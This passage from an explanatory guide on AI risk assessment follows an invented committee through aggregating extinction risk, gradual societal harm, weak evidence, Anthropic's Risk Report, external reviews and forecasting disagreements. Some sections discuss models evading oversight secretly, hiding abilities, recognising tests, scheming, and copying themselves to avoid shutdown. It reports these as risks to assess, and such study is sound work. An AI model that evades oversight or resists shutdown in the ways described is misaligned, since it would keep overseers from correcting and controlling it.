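The committee has several alternatives to a single total. The table applies three of them to the same invented figures.

| Method | If extinction is 1 in 10 million | If extinction is 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Single total | 811 expected deaths | 19 expected deaths |
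| Separate line | 11 expected deaths, with extinction listed separately | The same 11, with extinction listed separately |
| Cap of 1 million deaths per event | 11.1 expected deaths | 11.001 expected deaths |
| Chance of at least 1 million deaths | About 1 in 99,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |

If the committee lists extinction on a separate line, it can still use the well-supported figures, and everyone can see the range of the extinction estimate. But the committee will no longer have a single number to compare with a limit. It will also need a rule for how to use the extinction estimate in its decision, since otherwise Peter may treat it as a veto and Ruth may ignore it.

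Capping severity at a million deaths gives a stable total, but only by treating the death of everyone as no worse than the death of a million people. Few people believe that, and Peter doesn't. Raising the cap to 100 million would make the disputed probability matter again, because extinction would contribute 10 deaths to the total under one estimate and 0.1 under the other.

An exceedance probability, such as the chance of at least a million deaths, avoids multiplying a tiny chance by an enormous harm. Ruth and Peter could agree on that probability because more common disasters account for nearly all of it. However, it leaves out how far beyond a million the deaths might go. They could add the chance of at least a billion deaths, but they disagree about that number.

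The committee could also prohibit some outcomes outright. Taken literally, this raises the same problem as Nordhaus's asteroid, because almost any action has some tiny chance of contributing to a disaster. Prohibiting actions is more practical. For example, the company might refuse to let a model approve changes to its own safeguards, whatever the estimated risk. The company would then lose the benefits of those actions even when they were safe, and it could prohibit only the actions that somebody had thought of.

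The separate line seems the best default, with a few prohibited actions alongside it. Nordhaus offers a test of whether the separate line matters. A town might plan for any earthquake with at least a 1% chance per year and find that it should build at least 100 metres from the fault. It then repeats the analysis with the threshold lowered to 0.1%, then 0.01%, and so on. If the safe distance levels off, the town can use that distance, but if it keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, there is no best distance. Ruth and Peter can likewise add the rarer outcomes one at a time and see whether either would change their vote.

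They should do this for the change in risk the release causes, not for the total risk from AI. Nordhaus points out that even an overwhelming danger is irrelevant to a policy that can't affect it. If the chance of extinction is almost the same with and without the release, most of the 800 expected deaths cancel out in the comparison.

If the vote still depends on the unknown number, whether the harm can be reversed may decide it. Weitzman argued against waiting for better evidence about the climate because carbon dioxide stays in the air so long. If its concentration peaked at 800 parts per million and all emissions then stopped, it would still be about 650 after a century and 500 after a thousand years. A company that runs a model on its own computers is in a better position because it can withdraw access when something goes wrong, as long as it hasn't published the weights.

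### Separating catastrophe from the failure to recover

Sienicki and Sienicki divide the extreme risk into two parts, one of which is less speculative than the other:

chance of an existential outcome through catastrophe = chance of catastrophe × chance that preservation or recovery then fails

"Preservation" matters because some things must survive the catastrophe itself. Institutions can recover from a collapse, but extinction is irreversible. The equation is just a rule of probability, and Sienicki and Sienicki put no numbers in it.

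Suppose Ruth and Peter both estimate a 2% chance of a catastrophe. Ruth thinks preservation or recovery would fail 1% of the time, and Peter thinks it would fail 50% of the time.

| | Ruth | Peter |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 2% | 2% |
| Chance that preservation or recovery fails | 1% | 50% |
| Chance of an existential outcome | 0.02% | 1% |
| The same, if the chance of catastrophe halves | 0.01% | 0.5% |

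Ruth's and Peter's final figures differ by a factor of 50, entirely because they disagree about what life would be like after a disaster, which no test of the model can settle. Both still want to lower the 2% chance of catastrophe, Ruth mostly because of the catastrophe itself and Peter partly because it could lead to something worse.

However, lowering the 2% chance of catastrophe doesn't always lower the chance of an existential outcome, which Peter fears most. On his figures, half of the catastrophes are recoverable. If a safeguard prevented most of those and none of the others, the chance of catastrophe might fall from 2% to 1.2%. But the chance of an existential outcome would still be 1%, because the unrecoverable share of catastrophes would rise from half to five-sixths. Sienicki and Sienicki warn about this effect and advise comparing the combined risk before and after a safeguard,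 not the recovery rate alone. The committee should therefore ask which catastrophes a safeguard prevents as well as how many.

The split also leaves out the gradual handover of authority mentioned earlier, which could become permanent without any catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki add a separate term for this possibility to the product. If Peter puts that term at 0.5%, his total is 1.5%, and preventing every catastrophe would still leave the 0.5%.

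### Harm that builds up

Damage can also accumulate slowly and then end in disaster. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The paper contrasts this with the more familiar "decisive" hypothesis, in which the danger is an abrupt, very large event, such as a superintelligent system taking over.

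Her example is set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made reasonable public debate nearly impossible, household devices have become easy targets for criminals, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack that a healthier society might have survived cuts off power on three continents. Already unstable markets collapse, people distrust official instructions, and governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

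Slow damage would weaken society, raising both the chance of a catastrophe and the chance that society fails to recover from it. This gives Ruth a reason to care about surveillance and unemployment for their own sake, and Peter a reason to stop treating them as a distraction.

The claim that the collapse would be permanent is the weakest part of the scenario. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. But the pandemic is better evidence that harm spreads quickly than that societies would fail to recover from it. Her scenario shows how the harms could combine, but not how likely they are to do so.

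### Why the usual methods miss gradual harm

The state laws described earlier count only harm from a single incident. In Kasirzadeh's story, they might cover the attack on the power grids but not the years of damage that made it so destructive. If people lose influence gradually and no disaster follows, there is no incident to count.

Capability thresholds can miss gradual harm because they measure what one model can do. Gradual harm also depends heavily on how many people and institutions use the model, and for what. A mediocre model that half of a country's courts rely on might weaken human control more than a much more capable model that nobody uses.

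The extortion model from earlier multiplies attackers, attempts, success rate and damage. It assumes that every attack hits an equally healthy society, but in an accumulating crisis the hundredth attack does more damage than the first. Adding this effect would require knowing how quickly institutions weaken and recover.

Repeated short-term assessments can also hide a trend. If institutions lost 2% of their remaining ability to cope every three months, no quarterly report would look alarming, but after ten years they would have lost about 55% of their original ability. An assessor who resets the baseline with every report would miss this decline, which is another reason to fix the baseline's date.

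### What to track instead

Sienicki and Sienicki want people to keep the expertise, alternatives and authority they would need to take back decisions from AI systems. They suggest measuring these separately because they can move in different directions. A hospital might get cheaper and more accurate while its staff forget how to work without the software. Kasirzadeh also calls for early warning signals but leaves the choice of critical thresholds to later work. Some possible measures are:

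| What people might lose | What to measure |
|---|---|
| The ability to manage without AI | How long a hospital, bank or ministry can do its essential work with its AI systems switched off |
| Expertise | How many staff have done the work without AI in the past year |
| Alternatives | How long it would take to change supplier, and how many similar organisations use the same model |
| The power to challenge decisions | How long it takes to get a human review, and how many deliberately planted errors the reviewers catch |

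The last measure uses planted errors because the number of decisions reviewers overturn is ambiguous. A low number could mean that the AI system is nearly always right or that reviewers approve whatever it recommends.

Switching systems off for a day is the most informative of these tests and probably the most expensive. It would also give advance warning of the outcome Peter proposed earlier, a government that can't carry out its main legal duties for 30 days without AI. If a ministry could manage for 90 days one year, 60 the next and 40 the year after, people could respond before it fell below 30. Ruth can support the drill because ordinary software failures happen too.

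One company can't collect most of this information. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole financial system. The most advanced AI would also have central oversight. The comparison with financial regulation is useful but not very reassuring, since Nordhaus's examples of extreme events include the financial collapse of 2007–08. Financial regulators also have figures such as banks' debts and reserves, but nobody has comparable figures for how much a society depends on AI.

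It is also hard to say who should act when an indicator worsens, because no single release caused the problem. The committee could at least attach conditions to particular uses. For instance, before a hospital group buys the model for urgent decisions, the committee could require the group to show that it can work for three days without the model, and to repeat the test every year.

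## Checking an assessment: evidence, cost and outside review

Most people who rely on a risk assessment didn't help write it. Suppose Ruth and Peter's company wants to sell a product built on another developer's model, and all they have is the developer's published risk report. They can't rerun its tests or question its experts, but they can work out where the report is likely to be weak, starting with its method.

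### How the three approaches compare

| | Pathway-based assessment | Capability thresholds | Expected-harm standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Knowledge of how attacks and accidents unfold | Results from tests of the model | Both of these, plus a baseline and the size of each harm |
| Expert time | An afternoon for a rough map, months for a full one | Little for automated tests, a lot for trials with people | The most, because experts estimate every factor |
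| Speed | The map may last for several models, but its numbers won't | Often days, if the tests are automated | Usually months |
| Would two teams agree? | On familiar routes, but probably not on the whole map | On the score, but often not on what it means | Perhaps not even within a factor of ten |
| Could anyone show it was wrong? | Yes, if harm comes by a route that isn't on the map | Yes, if someone gets the model to do what it failed to do in the test | For common harms, but hardly ever for rare ones |

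Capability thresholds are the quickest to apply, which matters because a company could replace a model before evaluators have finished studying it. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for the check it published on September 1, and Anthropic published the safety document for Mythos 5.2 ten weeks later. METR's more thorough study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took 11 weeks. An estimate of expected harm from a panel of specialists would probably take at least as long.

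The longer study also shows that two teams could honestly report very different results from the same data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes METR's main analysis, in which a composite of Anthropic's benchmark scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9 (almost triple the pace), and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

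Expected-harm estimates do worst on the last row of the table. Suppose Ruth puts the chance of an accident that kills 50 people at 1 in 100,000 a year, and Peter puts it at 1 in 100. A year passes without one. Ruth was almost certain it would, and Peter thought it 99% likely, so they have learned very little about whose estimate is better. An accident would be strong evidence for Peter's estimate, which makes it 1,000 times more likely than Ruth's does, but that evidence would come only after 50 people had died.

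Common harms are easier to check. The estimate in the extortion example was 273 successful attacks a year by criminals using AI. If firms reported 600, something in the estimate would be wrong. If they reported 90, the estimate might be too high, or two-thirds of the victims might not have reported the attacks.

### What 22 experts found wrong with the evidence

All three methods depend on the same few kinds of evidence. Jackson and colleagues discussed them at their workshop with 22 experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, and published the results in September 2026.

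Benchmarks can show that a model has an ability, but not how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow. The participants also worried that models had reached the top scores on many tests, that a model might recognise a test, and that developers might game the tests or leave out some results. Companies have no standard template for reporting scores, so their scores are hard to compare. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. The participants wanted benchmarks designed for particular scenarios. For extortion, that might mean testing whether a beginner can get from one office computer to the main server, instead of using general hacking puzzles.

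Incident records usually show that an attack happened but not which tools the attackers used. Databases of software flaws typically don't record AI's role in an attack, even when other sources confirm it. Estimates of the damage vary widely between sources.

That leaves expert judgement, which is slow and expensive. Few people know enough about both AI and, say, breaking into company networks. Experts also struggle to give sensible estimates without tests or incidents to work from, so their answers aren't really a separate source of evidence. Jackson and colleagues think experts are used heavily partly to make up for poor tests. Insiders' impressions can also mislead. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR thought the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

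Simulated experts are cheaper, but they create a circularity problem because the estimates come from the same kind of system as the one being assessed. If the two systems share a blind spot, the estimates may reflect it.

Adding detail doesn't make up for weak evidence. The number of pairs of parameters grows quickly, from ten with five parameters to 45 with ten, and estimating how each pair is linked may add more uncertainty than it removes. If Ruth and Peter see a report with 30 parameters, they should ask how the assessor dealt with the 435 pairs. If the assessor assumed independence, the total could be far too low, as it was when two experts' averages hid a difference of $125 million.

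Many participants would rather have several simple risk models than one elaborate one. People can have more confidence in a result when models built on different assumptions agree on it. If the models disagree, people can find out which assumption is responsible. Weather forecasters also use several models, and they give more weight to those that have predicted well. Nobody can yet weight models of AI catastrophe this way, because none of them has a track record.

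### A wider list of problems

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford-led paper published in February, provides another list. It covers the whole process, from planning an assessment to reducing the risk, whereas the workshop concentrated on modelling. Four people worked on both papers, so any agreement between them is not fully independent.

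Most usefully, Ziosi and colleagues sort problems into three kinds: those where scientists don't yet agree on the right method, those where AI companies' practices conflict with established risk management, and those where everyone agrees on what to do but companies haven't done it properly.

This helps a reader decide how forgiving to be. A company can hardly be blamed for failing to measure what nobody knows how to measure. It has much less of an excuse when a safeguard it already had didn't cover all its users, as when Anthropic's biology filters didn't cover its contractors for 11 months. Ziosi and colleagues caution that a topic may have few entries on their list because people understand it too poorly to say what the problems are.

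### Testing a risk model before the disaster

Flood modellers can back-test their predictions by checking them against flood records, but AI risk modellers mostly can't. The workshop's participants recognised that nobody can show a model of catastrophic risk to be accurate without the catastrophes it is supposed to help prevent. They didn't solve this problem, but they suggested some partial checks.

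One way to check an assessment is sensitivity analysis, which means changing each input and seeing how far the answer moves. In the extortion example, Ruth and Peter could halve the assumed number of criminal groups and see whether the model still exceeds the committee's limit. If the answer barely changes, an error in that input matters less, though the answer can still be wrong. If the answer changes from safe to unsafe, they know to question that figure.

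Assessors can also test one part of the risk model by itself. Before the committee's trial with beginners on a practice network, the experts could write down what share of the beginners they expect to reach the main server. If they expect 30% and 70% succeed, they learn about their own judgement as well as about the AI model. The comparison works only if the experts predict before they see the result, and modellers often put new data straight into the risk model without comparing it with a prediction.

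The workshop also recommended logging every assumption, along with the evidence for it and the assessors' confidence in it. When someone documents a new kind of attack, the people who maintain the risk model can look up which assumptions it affects. The participants preferred updates prompted by such events to updates made only on fixed dates. A log also helps outsiders, who can't challenge an assumption they don't know about.

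### Anthropic's Risk Report as a specimen

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, is 186 pages long and covers the company's models up to July 15. It deals with misalignment (roughly, AI that acts against its developers' intentions), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment section is an argument with eight main claims, most of which include a likelihood expressed in words. Here are some of them in simpler language.

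| Claim | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|
| The models have a strong ability to evade oversight secretly | Unlikely |
| Expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about | Low |
| A severe misalignment runs through a model's behaviour and nobody has noticed | Very unlikely |
| If so, the company would prevent a catastrophe | Somewhat likely |
| Anthropic has considered enough routes to harm | Sufficient |

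Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in February. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company raised the rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". It also rated the risk from automated research "low". The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company sounded less sure about this risk than before, because its best tests of the relevant skills were no longer very informative.

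The structure is a strength because it lets Ruth and Peter find the claims under a conclusion and ask whether they are enough to support it. For example, four arguments support the claim that a severe, unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely", but Anthropic says each one on its own supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they may still justify the stronger conclusion, depending on whether they could all fail for the same reason.

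Suppose, for example, that the odds of the model having such a fault start out even, and each of four arguments halves them. The odds are then 1 to 16, or about a 6% chance. But if all four arguments depend on the assumption that the model isn't hiding anything, and there is a 20% chance that this assumption is wrong and the arguments are worthless, the chance of a fault is 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 15%.

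The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assigns probabilities to such words. On its scale, "very unlikely" means at most 10% and "unlikely" at most 33%, so the shared assumption would move the result from one to the other. Anthropic seems well aware of the danger. Its first claim is that the models have limited ability to hide things, and the first limitation it lists is that it may have underestimated that ability.

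Words like "low" are also hard to compare with a limit. If Ruth and Peter will accept at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster each year, they can't tell from "low" whether the model is within that limit. They would have to ask the developer for a numerical range.

Much of the evidence behind the claims is not public. The public version put the speedup in Anthropic's research at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the company considered a greater speedup plausible in the private version. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, which nobody could have worked out from the public version.

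Anthropic also included its own model Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. The review might catch a gap in the argument, but it is weak evidence about whether models like Claude can be trusted.

A reader in a hurry might do better to look for plain facts than for ratings. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says that most of the coverage led with the misalignment rating, and describes the gap in the filters as more serious. An outsider could not have found that gap by reading the February report, because finding it required access to the company's records.

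### Looking for routes the developer missed

Google DeepMind published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, partly because that would take the stealth of a very skilled human.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers drew up their own routes to severe harm and compared them with DeepMind's. They soon found examples of enormous damage that involved no stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than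 four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike failures were both ordinary mistakes by people with access to an important system. An AI model with the same access could make the same kind of mistake, whether or not it had aims of its own. The examples don't show that Gemini would do so, and Knight Capital's loss was below the $1 billion that the reviewers used to define severe harm. But the CrowdStrike failure shows that severe harm can happen without stealth.

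The review took about four months of one person's time in total, which Ruth and Peter don't have, but they can do a shorter version. Before they open the developer's report, each spends an hour listing ways the model could do serious damage in the product they want to sell. Then they check whether the report covers each one. They write their lists first because, after reading someone else's, it is hard to think of anything that isn't on it.

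### Why the estimates may come out low

A developer that assesses its own model usually wants to release it, and a low risk estimate makes that easier. An assessor who is unsure about four numbers can lower the estimate without lying, by settling each of them slightly in the company's favour.

In the extortion example, AI raised expected harm from $100 million a year to $328 million. That increase of $228 million exceeded the committee's limit of $150 million. If the assessor lowers each of the four factors for criminals with AI by 10%, the total falls to about $215 million (328 × 0.9⁴) and the increase to about $115 million, so the model passes even though no single change looks unreasonable.

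Other choices are harder to notice, such as which attacks to include or when to stop testing. Jackson and colleagues also point out that a company may keep quiet about a danger it has found if admitting it could lead to a lawsuit. The participants suggested legal protection for those who report such dangers in good faith. Outside evaluators can also have biases. One who depends on the developer for the next contract may judge it too leniently, while one who raises money by warning about AI may be tempted to judge it too harshly.

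Some participants thought developers should build at least the basic risk model, since they know their systems best, and that outsiders should then test it with information of their own. They agreed that nobody who helps a developer with its risk model should later audit it. One idea for further research is to assign auditors at random, so a developer can't choose a lenient one.

Participants were less sure who should bring the different risk models together. The IPCC does this for the climate, but it works by consensus, which they noted has let governments press for lower estimates. For sharing incidents, they liked a system in which NASA collects aviation safety reports. It was set up because companies hesitated to give data directly to their regulator.

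### What an outside reviewer was allowed to do

Ruth and Peter should read a review's terms before its conclusions, whoever carries it out. METR published several checks of Anthropic's work between September and November 2026, on quite different terms. The table compares three of them, including the *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026).

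| What METR checked | What it had to go on | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Ten business days with the model, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview | Review and edit it, though METR approved the final version |
| The misalignment part of the Risk Report | Only the company's internal version of the report | Veto or redact it, though it redacted nothing |
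| How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Eleven weeks of internal data and talks with researchers, but no use of unreleased models | Redact it, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR learned most from the third check, but readers can verify little of it. METR conceded that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The workshop favoured a compromise in which assessors publish the structure of an assessment and show the sensitive numbers only to trusted technical bodies. Ruth and Peter could then at least see which factors the assessor had multiplied together.

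In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It also said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

### Audits that are now on the way

Anthropic made that announcement after signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026 that includes working with outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors and set up internal safety teams by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have standards to check against.

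Illinois has gone further by requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes the state's law as the first in any state to require such audits.

A developer that released a model every ten weeks would release about five between yearly audits. An auditor could still find out whether the company follows its own procedures, and might well notice a safeguard that had been off for 11 months. But if Ruth and Peter want to know about a model that came out last week, the latest audit will probably cover its predecessors instead.

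## Getting people who disagree to accept an assessment

An auditor can confirm that a company followed its own rules, but Ruth or Peter could read a clean audit and still reject the result. There are four things they might agree or disagree about:

- Facts: what the model can do, how likely a harm is, and how bad it would be.
- Method: which tests and calculations should count.
- Tolerable harm: how much risk is worth accepting for the benefits.
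- Action: whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back.

People can agree on the size of a risk, on whether it is tolerable, or on what to do about it, and agreement on one doesn't guarantee agreement on the others. Ruth and Peter could both accept that a release adds three expected deaths a year and disagree about whether that is tolerable. They could also both vote for a delay while disagreeing about nearly everything else. Researchers have mostly studied agreement on the size of a risk, and their results are not encouraging.

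### Eight weeks of argument

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people sceptical about AI catastrophe and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, and the other two were experts in the field. The concerned group were all experts, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read background material, argued online and met in pairs on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

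The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below 1 million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. A permanent dictatorship over a large, rich population would not count.

| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
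| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six attributed this to how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4, which had just come out. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

Such stubbornness is common. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents, on various topics, whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said, in effect, that it was complicated.

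### The questions behind the gap

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", which are questions whose answers would change people's estimates of extinction risk. They mainly looked for questions that would be answered by 2030. For the most promising ones, each participant estimated how likely the event in question was and how likely extinction would be if it happened.

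The best question for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. One sceptic initially put the risk at 0.2%, and one concerned participant put it at 22.9%. A "yes" would move them further apart, to about 0.22% and 30.5%, while a "no" would bring them closer, to just under 0.2% and 19.4%. Both thought "no" was more likely, so on average the answer would narrow the gap, but only by about one percentage point, or 5%.

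The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, points out that this is to be expected, because if a single question could reliably remove most of the disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less.

Some answers would push the groups further apart. The most informative question for the concerned group was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would say by 2030 that their estimates had halved. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question wouldn't change their estimates. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. A company that wants its outside review to persuade both Ruth and Peter should therefore let both of them help choose the reviewer.

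People can also accept the same fact and draw opposite conclusions from it. Rosenberg and colleagues asked what it would mean if the world economy grew by more than 15% in one year before 2070. Ten participants said this would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others saw it as a sign that dangerous AI was coming. Before the committee pays for a test, Ruth and Peter should each write down which way each possible result would shift their view.

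People who disagree also can't defer to whichever group has the better record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts that superforecasters and experts had made in 2022. On 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate.

### Where the two groups came closer

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about less extreme outcomes and longer periods. In this table, a "bad outcome" means that AI causes extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in average wellbeing to below 4 out of 10. Each figure is a separate median, so the periods don't add up to the total.

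| Outcome | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| AI exceeds people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI intentionally causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI causes the deaths of over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| People misuse AI and wellbeing falls sharply by 2100 | 4% | 2% |
| A bad outcome before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
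| A bad outcome from 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| A bad outcome from 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| A bad outcome in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The groups mostly disagree about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that many species died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

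Asking about outcomes other than extinction reduces disagreement, but only up to a point. The sceptics were slightly more worried than the concerned group about misuse that makes life much worse. But the groups' estimates of the chance that 60% of humanity would die still differed by a factor of 32, so they disagree about more than whether a few people would survive. Near-agreement about the next thousand years is also of little help to a committee that has to make a decision soon.

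McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, searched more systematically for useful questions. They interviewed 24 people, 21 of them experts, and asked which plausible events would change their estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI. They then asked which later events would matter if the first ones had happened, and so on, to build a branching tree. They wrote 75 questions from the interviews, and eight superforecasters estimated how much each answer would change their minds. The questions that would be resolved by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular questions on forecasting websites.

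One of the best questions was whether AI systems in some country would take away people's basic powers by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year or by preventing 5% of adults from voting in a national election. Both superforecasters and experts found questions about concrete harms informative. Experts also cared about whether researchers had aligned AI with human intentions, which superforecasters found less informative. This is weak evidence because there were so few participants, but it fits the earlier study, in which sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and said that real demonstrations would shift their views.

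### What forecasters said in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June of that year. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters were therefore no more sceptical than experts about harm of this size.

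The survey also asked about a much larger disaster, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The last row of the table comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which asked four leading AI models a similar question in September.

| Who | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
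| Experts overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

"Slow" means that AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and "rapid" means that it can match or beat the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' estimates for 2050 and 2100 are five times higher in the rapid case. That part of the disagreement should shrink, since by 2030 everyone will see which case is closer to the truth.

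The AI models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark, which is a good reason to take such forecasts seriously for near-term events, but a much weaker reason to do so for 2100.

A committee can do more with a narrower question. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. That increase amounts to about 1,200 expected deaths a year. Ruth and Peter can check whether their model has those abilities without mentioning extinction.

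### A survey that put two kinds of disaster in one category

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk on a single scale. The Delphi study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of severity to show how likely they thought each level was in the next five years.

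The scale, published by the research group MIT FutureTech, covers ten types of harm. These are the entries for two of them.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Worse injuries, but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
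| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths "or existential threat to humanity" | $100 billion or more |

The experts answered for two scenarios. In "business as usual", nobody adds new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", companies and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Here are the experts' average estimates of the chance of a catastrophic outcome for five of the risks.

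| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI that pursues unintended goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigation, only five stayed above 10%, though all 24 stayed above 5%. The researchers deliberately left the mitigations vague, so the experts may have had different policies in mind.

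The top level combines very different outcomes. Suppose Ruth and Peter each give it 20 points. Ruth is thinking of a software failure that costs banks $150 billion, while Peter gives 15 of his points to that failure and five to human extinction. The survey would record them as agreeing. The researchers recognise part of the problem, and say that a worldwide authoritarian regime that nobody can remove might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. But nobody can work out from the published averages how much of the 21.5% is extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey had two disaster categories, and $100 billion in damage was enough only for the smaller one.

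This may not matter for choosing which risks to study first, but it does when someone compares the results with a limit. The researchers say that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under many risk frameworks. This seems right for a million deaths, but a $100 billion loss spread across the world economy is a harder case.

### Agreeing on a measure for different reasons

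Ruth and Peter might do better to skip the facts and look for actions they both support. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed that people often settle a particular case without settling the principles behind it. In one of his examples, people support the same law protecting endangered species for different reasons: some believe they have duties to nature, others want stable ecosystems, and others hope that an obscure plant will turn out to contain a medicine.

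In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that people who focus on near-term AI harms and people who focus on long-term ones should cooperate on selected policies that serve both, while keeping their separate views. In a joint article in *Asterisk*, for example, people with very different forecasts agreed on audits and transparency.

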